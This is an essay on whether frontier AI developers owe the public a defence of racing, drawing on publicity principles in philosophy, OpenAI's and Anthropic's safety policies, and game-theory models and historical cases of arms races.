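Elected governments have not necessarily accepted the risk of the race, though an executive might argue that they have in effect done so. Bessent's "We can't pause" sounds like encouragement, but a government can encourage a company, or leave it alone, without having examined the particular risk and accepted it. An American government can also accept that risk only for Americans. If it did authorise the race, Archard's argument would make American citizens accomplices, which would give them a further reason to demand the facts.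 Customers do not authorise the race by paying for a chatbot, just as airline passengers do not authorise the airline to endanger people on the ground.

### Asking for authority

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders (2024) proposes eight principles for people racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first of which is that they should seek authority for their decisions that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. By AGI he means AI roughly able to do most things a human can. Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than most humans, and then resigned.

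Saunders's main historical case is the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from most of Congress. He accepts that some secrets are legitimate, but sets an extremely high bar for hiding a project from the legislature. He thinks that if the project's leaders seriously doubted Congress would approve, that was a reason to tell it. When a risk falls on the whole world, a developer should ideally also involve people in other countries and try to measure public opinion directly, because governments may represent it badly when there has been no public debate.

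Developers need not consult more people when doing so would take too long or leak information to an enemy. But Saunders does not accept the risk of leaks as a general excuse. Developers need to identify a specific threat, based on current intelligence, and they can often ask people about hypothetical situations in advance without revealing anything. At a minimum, someone without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision.

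The second principle forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Under the next four, which concern the race itself, developers should write down when they would stop, check how close their rivals really are, weigh how bad it would be for a rival to win, and seriously try the alternatives. Under the last, people should notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles, and Saunders thinks the safest default then is to leave.

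The seventh principle, not to give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable, can conflict with the first. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein went to an elected government when they warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible. By the end they had no say in how the government used it. Szilard petitioned President Truman to give Japan a chance to accept surrender terms before the US used the bomb, but the petition never reached him. A developer that seeks a government's authority may likewise end up handing the technology to a few officials who answer to hardly anyone.

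Saunders thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic fell short. OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the company's safety advisers on whether a dangerous model was safe enough to deploy, and its plans did not make clear whether any outsider would have a say. Anthropic successfully lobbied to remove a new state body from SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Saunders had hoped this body would recruit experts and represent the public in high-risk decisions. Anthropic objected that the body's mandate was too vague and that it might harm start-ups. A company can oppose one body and still accept oversight from others, and Saunders admits this one might have worked badly. But he fairly complains that Anthropic could have tried to improve it or proposed a better one.

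### Who should hear the defence?

Most of the people with the best claim to an explanation from a frontier developer lack the power to question it and act on what they hear.

The people whom the race endangers have the strongest claim to a defence, and if the danger is extinction, that means everyone. Someone in Indonesia who does not vote for Congress, own shares in the company or work there is not an accomplice in Archard's sense. Eight billion people cannot cross-examine a developer, but it can publish its reasons to them and take questions from their governments and journalists. A government that dislikes the answers can do little more on its own than close its market to the company.

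Citizens of the developer's home country are less obviously bystanders, because their government may be encouraging the race and they may gain if their country wins. However, they can elect legislators with the power to summon executives and change the law, so Thompson's theory fits them best. But Americans, for example, are only about 4% of the people at risk, and they may be tempted to accept a danger to everyone else for a national advantage.

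Governments can hear secrets without publishing them, hire experts and stop a project, but a government that is itself racing is hardly an impartial judge. Thompson told American government ethics officers in 1991 that officials primarily serve all citizens, not their superiors or even their own consciences. So if an executive explains the company's reasons privately to a minister, citizens have received an answer only if the minister then accounts to them for accepting those reasons.

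Shareholders have clear legal standing, can often replace the board, and are the people executives actually act for. If Archard's reasoning about voters extends to shareholders, they are accomplices who profit from the race, and a defence that satisfies them may show only that racing is profitable.

Employees know the most, and they can refuse to work. Saunders describes how they helped change OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for assessing dangerous models. An early draft did not say whether the company would release a system it knew to be critically dangerous. A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models in the two highest risk categories unless it could reduce the risk. But employees also build the models, and they often own shares. Saunders doubts that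 people who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. By the time he wrote, many or all of the people who had spoken up with him had left the company.

### Can an audience be too broad?

Saunders's first principle drew doubts in the comments on *Principles for the AGI Race*. The commenter Raemon wanted it to be true, but observed that broad audiences are often confused and drift towards the lowest common denominator. Another reader described part of the worry as public pressure leading organisations to do public relations when they should be telling the truth. Raemon pointed to the essay *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, which calls choosing too broad an audience one of the biggest mistakes people make about accountability. Larger groups can only hold people to simpler principles, so a company that answers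 to millions of people may end up defending only the points simple enough for a slogan.

Saunders conceded that the principle was "pretty under-defined" and that he had perhaps been too idealistic. But he asked whether developers were trying to expand the circle at all.

The essay's advice to choose a few discerning critics suits people who want help living up to their own principles. Executives who race have a further obligation to the people they endanger, whether or not those people would make good critics, and a defendant does not normally pick the jury. In his lecture, Thompson discusses Alan Cranston, one of five senators investigated over their dealings with the banker Charles Keating. Cranston objected to anyone judging his conduct by how it would look to a reasonable person. "You were not there. I was there," he said. Thompson replied that "only I can judge" is out of place in a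 democracy. Executives who say that outsiders cannot understand their models are making a similar objection, though they may be right about most outsiders.

One commenter would have put more weight on informing the public than on gaining authority from it. The commenter thought that if people knew how capable the models were, how a company decides whether a model is safe, and what that process had concluded, there would be natural ways to avoid huge problems. Informing the public would be easier than achieving Saunders's principle, and it would make slogans harder to sustain. But a company could fully inform people and still carry on against their wishes.

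The commenters also argued about how far the benefits of a developer's decision must exceed the harms. Saunders had suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times as large. A reader replied with a hypothetical American project that had an 8% chance of ending in an AI takeover, compared with 50% for its Chinese rival. Requiring a tenfold margin would rule out the American project, even if independent experts had checked both figures. Saunders withdrew the number, at least for risks of this kind, and said he wanted something more like 95% confidence that a decision was beneficial, after allowing for bias.

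Another reader suggested asking how many people without conflicts of interest had thought carefully about the decision, how varied they were, and how much they agreed. If the developer had published its evidence and scientists around the world broadly accepted it, this reader would be fairly happy for the project to go ahead. If only employees and about ten hand-picked advisers had studied it, the reader would wonder whether their own side was in the wrong.

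A group like that could check whether 8% was an honest estimate, but it could not settle whether an 8% risk was worth taking, because knowing a lot about AI does not entitle anyone to accept a risk of death on other people's behalf.

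## Is it enough that a decision could be defended in public?

The head of a frontier developer may accept that the public deserves a defence of racing but not offer one, because she is confident she could give a good one if she had to. Philosophers disagree about whether being able to give a defence is enough.

### Kant's test and what came after it

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. By this test, I do others an injustice if announcing my maxim would defeat my purpose or give everyone who heard it reason to resist me.

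One of Kant's examples resembles a race. Some small states fear that a neighbour has grown strong enough to crush them, and they consider attacking it together before it attacks them. If they announced this principle, the neighbour would strike first, so Kant concludes that the attack would be unjust.

Under this test of hypothetical publicity, a decision passes if its maker could defend it were it to become public, even if nothing is ever published. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity notes that Kant's test only identifies wrongs, so passing it does not show that an action is right. The test also applies to the maxim, not to the action itself or the person's real motives, so both can be kept secret. Kant gave a reason for caution about maxims that pass, which is that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his maxims.

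Zinkin (2016) finds a more demanding idea in Kant, a moral duty not to keep our maxims secret. Christine Korsgaard had argued that people may sometimes sidestep the moral law when they face evil. Zinkin replies that, in a world that is far from ideal, we should deal with evil by being open about our maxims. On her reading, a leader who secretly does wrong for a good cause cannot excuse the secrecy by pointing to how bad his opponents are.

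In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied publicity to the basic rules of a society. Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice should choose ones that everyone can know and accept, while knowing that everyone else accepts them too. This excludes principles that work only if people are mistaken about them. But Rawls's condition applies to the rules of shared institutions, so an official could satisfy it without announcing each decision made under those rules.

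Actual publicity requires decision-makers to disclose the decision and their reasons, before or after they act. David Luban, in "The Publicity Principle" (1996), suggested that the best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity is to raise the chance that they will face it. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), ask officials to give the public both their reasons and the information people need to assess them. An official who only imagines the public's reaction will not hear the objections she failed to think of.

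Thompson (1999) returned to the problem three years later in *Democratic Secrecy*. Some policies that citizens would approve of stop working once everyone knows about them, so a democracy that published everything would have to give them up. Thompson defends second-order publicity, which means open debate about the rules for keeping secrets while the secrets themselves stay secret. For example, a legislature can publicly debate whether the police may use unmarked cars and still not reveal which cars they are.

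*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's defence and approaches the problem through another feature of political authority, that its commands bind people whatever their content. If this feature can justify any secrets, it can justify only those of a body with authority over the people concerned, and a frontier developer has no such authority.

### Acts that are right only in secret

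The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued against publicity in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He held that secrecy can make an action right that would otherwise be wrong. He saw that this opinion might do harm if it became popular, and concluded that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

Two invented cases show what second-order publicity allows and what it rules out. In the first, a central bank secretly lends to a sound bank that is the subject of a false rumour, because announcing the loan would frighten depositors. Thompson could accept this, since people can still openly debate whether central banks should make such loans. In the second, an examiner passes a deserving student who fell just short of the pass mark. If students learned that examiners did this, many would demand the same and the marks would mean less, so the examiner has to hide the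 rule as well as the act. Second-order publicity rules that out, while Sidgwick's position allows it whenever the results are good enough.

Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer still defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They think anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept that it is sometimes right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly or recommend in public. The effects of an act can depend on who finds out about it, so it is hard to see how a consistent consequentialist could disagree.

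*What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it or rely on it in their decisions. An AI developer could follow an esoteric rule. Its leaders might want their engineers, rivals and regulators to believe that safety tests are never optional, while privately believing that the most careful company may skip some to stay in front.

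In *Publicity in morality*, a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Brad Hooker notes that they too see strong consequentialist reasons for supporting transparency in most circumstances. Those reasons look especially strong for a developer. Sidgwick's defence of secret acts works only if the executive is right about the consequences and the act stays secret. Secrecy shuts out the people who might tell her she is wrong, and she has a great deal to gain from concluding that she is right. Some secret acts may still be justified, but outsiders cannot tell which, and an executive cannot use Sidgwick's defence in public without giving up the secrecy it depends on.

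### Two weeks of testing

Suppose a developer has planned six weeks of safety testing for a new model. After four weeks, it learns that a rival will release a similar model in a week. The chief executive cancels the remaining tests and releases the model that day. Those tests would have checked whether users can get round the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. She believes that her company is more careful than its rival and that customers tend to stay with the first model they adopt. Hardly anyone outside the company knows that it had planned six weeks of testing.

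In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness there, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". If software can do in two days what took people two weeks, a shorter review may lose nothing. In the invented case, however, the company skips the tests without having found a faster way to run them.

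If the executive applies the hypothetical test, she is judging herself, and she chooses both how to describe her maxim and whom to imagine listening. She might honestly believe that "we release when more testing would add little" and "we cut testing when a rival is about to beat us" both describe what she did, but only the first sounds sensible. Her investors would probably be satisfied, but a nurse in Jakarta might ask why a rival's release date should affect how much testing the model needs.

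Kant's version constrains her more, because a maxim fails if announcing it would defeat its purpose. Suppose everyone knew that the company cuts two weeks of testing whenever it would otherwise come second. The rival could also cut two weeks, release on day 21 and still be a week ahead, and both models would have had less testing. The company gains from its maxim only by surprise, as Kant's small states would have done. However, this assumes that rivals respond to disclosure by speeding up, which is disputed. A developer so far ahead that nobody could catch it might also announce the maxim without losing its advantage, but that would not make skipping the tests any safer.

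If she actually had to make the decision public, she would have to announce the cut, admit that the rival was the reason and say what the company had not tested. Other people could then describe the cut in the terms she had avoided. If she announced it before the release, customers could wait and officials could try to stop her, but afterwards they could only judge her. Either way, she would have to leave out some details, because attackers could use a list of untested safeguards to decide where to begin.

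Requiring her to publish every decision immediately would also prevent some good ones. If the tests had shown that the model could break into software used by hospitals, she might have quietly warned the software's maker and held the model back until there was a fix. Announcing this immediately would have helped attackers. John Major had a similar reason for keeping his talks with the IRA secret.

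Under second-order publicity, people would debate when testing may be shortened before any executive faced the choice. They might agree that a developer may drop up to two weeks of tests if it has completed the tests for the gravest dangers, tells a regulator the same day and publishes its reasons within three months. An executive who kept to these terms could make the cut in secret without evading anyone. The executive in the example would not meet them, because biological weapons would surely count among the gravest dangers.

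But the secrecy that such a rule allows would also hide a breach of it. If the executive skipped the tests anyway and told the regulator that she had finished them, the people who agreed to the rule would not know. If only she checks whether she followed the rule, she is again defending herself to an imagined audience, so someone else has to be able to read the company's records and act on them. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation on secrecy and self-government, argues that mandating disclosure is rarely enough even where openness is the aim, and proposes adversarial practices for checking unjustifiable secrecy.

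### Published rules about careless rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced in advance how the conduct of their rivals may affect their own precautions. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December of that year and rewrote it in April 2025. Among the changes that OpenAI announced was that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would do so only on these terms:

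- It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause at the time. The clause appears to have remained in place. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations, which said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). But when OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that a model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity,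 it still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

The last of the four terms ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company in the field. If every developer had the same clause, the others could all lower their standards to just above that company's, and each could still truthfully say it was more careful. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but whether it would depends on how large an increase in risk OpenAI counts as meaningful.

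Anthropic started from a stricter position and moved further. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, begun in 2023, committed it for more than two years not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones, but many people thought the promise was firm. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version and said it would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead, as Purnell reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals*.

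Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic is using the race argument to justify relaxing a promise. It adds that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the unconditional commitment before the necessity existed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

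An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in light of its competitors' conduct. Much of it concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
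| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No specific commitment to delay |

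The last row, which is not in the appendix, covers cases where neither of the first two situations applies. People usually make the race argument in such cases. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases that the appendix does not cover, but that wording leaves the decision with the company.

Anthropic has promised to explain itself if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. It must then say in its regular risk reports how its models and precautions compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,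 must both approve the report.

When several developers each defend a decision by pointing to how little risk it adds, the total risk can still rise substantially. Suppose five developers each add 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe if they keep all their safeguards, and 2 points if they relax them. If all five keep their safeguards, the total is about 5%. After the first developer relaxes, each of the others can say that doing the same would add only one point to a danger that exists anyway. If they all reason this way, the total reaches about 10%, even though each has described its own contribution accurately. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own addition to the total is limited, so its reports should reveal the problem, though they would not solve it.

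### Does announcing the rule in advance count?

Publishing these clauses is better than relaxing safeguards quietly. People can object to a clause before a company uses it, and the company will find it harder to invent a convenient principle afterwards. In the testing example, a published clause would also have let outsiders check whether the executive did what she had said she would do.

Second-order publicity, however, requires a debate about the rule, and these companies wrote their rules themselves. Anthropic's board approves changes in consultation with the Trust, and the company promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened oversight, such as giving the Trust a say in who reviews the risk reports. But the public could comment only on rules already in force and had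 no part in deciding them. Kant's remark about overwhelming power also applies here, since a company that nobody can stop can announce almost any rule.

The rules also depend on facts that outsiders can barely check. Anthropic's research threshold is met if, among other things, the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a share filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, but did not say which models it meant or when it expected them. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

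METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen much more than the public had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. With the number so close to 2, the answer depends heavily on definitions, and Anthropic had revised its definition on 8 July, explaining that the threshold had proved difficult to put into practice.

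According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The arrangement has some of what Thompson wanted. Anthropic has published its grounds for redacting, outsiders know that it withheld something and why, and a reviewer who saw the evidence could say publicly that it mattered. But METR could neither publish that evidence nor order Anthropic to act on it.

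Meeting the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay, because the first two commitments also depend on where its competitors stand. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Even so, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in late November that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The wait may well reduce the danger, but it is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it.

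OpenAI's clause has the same weakness. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, senior leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers, though a board committee oversees their decisions. So people inside the company would decide whether a rival had really changed the risks and whether relaxing the safeguards was harmless. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 text, criticises the framework for settling so little about the level of assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Outsiders have even had trouble learning who does the preparedness work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

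OpenAI could fix much of this without rewriting its four terms. It could let a regulator or an independent panel decide whether they were met, show that body the evidence in confidence, and wait for its decision before lowering any safeguard. In its policy, Anthropic already favours something similar for the whole industry, with third parties deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. The people at risk would still need a say in the rule itself, so someone would have to consult them or their representatives before the company adopted it.

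## Would candour about racing make the race more dangerous?

The invented executive who cancelled two weeks of testing has a better reason than embarrassment to keep quiet. If she announces the cut, her rival will hear about it and may cancel tests too. A frontier developer cannot explain itself to the people it endangers without also informing its competitors. If they respond by taking more risks, its candour harms the people who wanted the explanation.

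Whether this happens depends on what the developer reveals. It could disclose four kinds of thing:

- its capabilities and lead, such as how much of its research an unreleased model does and how far behind it believes its rivals are
- its plans, such as when it will train the next model and what would make it stop
- its risk estimates, such as a 10% chance that its work ends in catastrophe
- its motives, such as fear of a careless rival or a wish to get rich

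### Capabilities and lead

A rival that learns it is slightly behind may skimp on safety to catch up, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. Investors tend to give more money to whoever is ahead, so publishing a lead can widen it, and a developer that needs money has a reason to exaggerate its progress. A government that learns who is ahead might regulate the leader, take over its project or start one of its own.

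*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how rivals respond. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster.

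A team receives 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, teams settle into an equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own safety level.

If neither of two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 knows either team's capability, both choose complete safety and each wins half the time. A team that lowered its safety level by 0.01 would win an extra 0.5% of the time. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it would now face a 1% risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to lower its safety level.

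If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, because a strong team can expect to win even with precautions while a weak one has to take risks. With capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, the safety levels are 0.6 and 0.5, and the stronger team wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

If everyone knows both capabilities, the stronger team can see that its rival would score 1.0 by abandoning all precautions. To match that score, it has to cut its own safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. But if the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.4, the stronger team could take every precaution and still stay ahead, whereas it would accept a 10% risk if it knew only its own capability.

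Public information therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the two teams know | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

In the first column, more information always increases the danger, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues emphasise. In the second column, where the teams are less hostile and cutting safety matters more relative to skill, publishing capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

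A developer deciding what to publish already knows a good deal about its own models, so it cannot return to the top row. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that row roughly described AI research, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The choice now is between the other two rows, and no general answer follows from the model.

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a number for how decisive the race is. A state whose performance is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6, and almost always when it is 50. In the case the paper plots, which has high enmity, publishing capabilities is more dangerous than concealing them when decisiveness is above 6, and safer when it is below. When luck matters enough, cutting safety improves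 a state's chance of winning so little that even close rivals mostly don't do it.

They expect races to become more decisive as the route to the technology becomes clearer. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in 1939, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. If frontier developers can now predict fairly well how much another round of training will improve their models, the case for hiding capabilities is stronger than it was when AI development was mostly guesswork.

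Hostility also affects whether a large lead calms a rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a moderately adversarial state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But in related work that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. A developer's announcement that it is a year ahead might persuade a commercial competitor to slow down but alarm a hostile government.

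In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom distinguishes telling a rival about a lead from giving the lead away. Publishing code and algorithms lets others catch up, which may leave a careful developer no time to pause. If a safety mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a one-month lead cannot add it without falling behind. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities could intensify the race but would also help governments and the public prepare.

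There is therefore a good argument for keeping technical methods secret, and often for keeping the exact size of a narrow lead secret too. The argument is much weaker for the broad facts about what a model can do, because society needs those facts to prepare for it.

### Plans, and rivals who can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can reward a rival for holding back. But real developers watch one another for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race or pace themselves so that safety research can keep up.

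When the danger is low compared with the profits from racing, pacing breaks down no matter how well the firms can see each other's progress. When the danger is high enough, they can keep pacing even if they learn of each other's progress very late. In between, each firm can sustain pacing by threatening to race if the other does, but the threat works only if they detect cheating quickly. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races secretly for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

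The time it takes a firm to discover that its rival is secretly racing can determine whether the rival gains by doing so. With the profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability exceeds safety, keeping to the slower pace is worth 0.400 to each firm. If discovery takes half a unit of time, secret racing is worth 0.395, and the firms would keep to the slower pace. If it takes a whole unit, secret racing is worth 0.410, and they would abandon that pace.

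Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before they release a model. A firm could do this by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside expert with continuing, employee-like access. The evaluator could keep technical details confidential but would have to tell the rival whether the firm was still keeping to the agreed pace.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, covers the case where stopping is irreversible. If the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. When the firms cannot observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

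Both papers assume that firms calculate carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Pairs of participants raced for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Every Unsafe choice also raised the chance of a personal setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

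The researchers had predicted that participants would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Further exploration of the data from 338 participants showed that people tended to copy their opponents. For someone who had just played Safe and was level in the race, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90%. Falling behind also encouraged Unsafe choices. The researchers had not set out to test these patterns, and because everyone could see their opponent's moves, the experiment did not test whether hiding them would have helped. Still, the patterns support the executive's fear that announcing a cut in testing would lead her rival to make one.

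The experiment is more encouraging about disclosing plans to be careful, because people whose opponents had played Safe were more likely to switch to Safe themselves. A developer may have good reason to hide its training schedule, which a rival could use to time a release. But "we will stop if you do" can influence a rival only if the rival hears it and can check it. Investors might sell their shares if they hear about a possible pause, but that would hurt the company, and the argument for secrecy is supposed to be about danger to everyone else. The developer may prefer not to publish its stopping conditions partly because governments could hold it to them.

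### Racing against nobody

If competitors keep their progress secret, they may not discover that nobody is racing them. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay that draws mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, describes two cases.

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were afraid that Hitler would get one first. Germany considered a crash programme but decided against it in June 1942. Its physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction that December, and at its peak their programme cost 0.4% of US GDP. Most of the American work therefore took place after Germany had decided not to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would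 have done nothing for the bomb".

American openness would not have revealed what Germany was doing, and Germany was unlikely to tell its enemies. Better information might not have stopped the American programme either, since it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, while the war against Japan was still going on. The case also gives defenders of secrecy some support, because according to the essay, the Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because its spies had learned so much from the American project.

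Secrecy played a larger part in the missile gap. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force and the CIA secretly predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. Ellsberg, then an analyst at the defence research organisation RAND, worked up to seventy hours a week on how to survive the attack he thought was coming. In 1961 a highly classified estimate put the Soviet total at four. The Americans had about forty, and went on to build more than a thousand by 1965.

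Hardly anyone outside the government could check the predictions, and the analysts who could read them shared the same urgent mission. But Khrushchev's boasts were public, and his false claims about capabilities did more harm than silence would have. AI developers also have reasons to exaggerate, since they need to impress investors.

True claims can also fail. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States was ending its biological weapons programme, and it did. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty that followed, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In October 1961, an American official made clear in a speech that Washington had seen through the Soviet missile bluff, and the Soviets seem to have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later they tested the most powerful nuclear weapon ever exploded.

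Emery-Xu and colleagues read the missile gap as a case where private information made a race worse. They contrast it with Sputnik, the first satellite. Its launch in 1957 showed everyone that the Soviets were narrowly ahead and set off the space race. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't show which effect is more common.

A developer that justifies its speed by pointing to a rival makes the same kind of claim as the wartime scientists and the analysts at RAND. It can usually publish its reasons for thinking the rival is close without helping the rival, which already knows its own progress. If some sources need protection, the developer can show them to an outside examiner who doesn't share its sense of mission.

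### Risk estimates

An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe doesn't help a rival build a better model, though it could affect how fast the rival goes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger need not restrain a race, contrary to common belief. A catastrophe would hit every competitor, whoever caused it, so the danger gives none of them a reason to prefer going second. Suppose the winner of a safe race gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins, going first is worth 80 on average and going second is worth 16. If the risk is 50%, the figures are 50 and 10, so going first is still better.

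This will discourage anyone who hopes that frightening estimates will slow the race, but it doesn't justify hiding them. Rivals who ignore an estimate don't speed up because of it. The reasoning also assumes that if one competitor holds back, another will go ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can respond to each other, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

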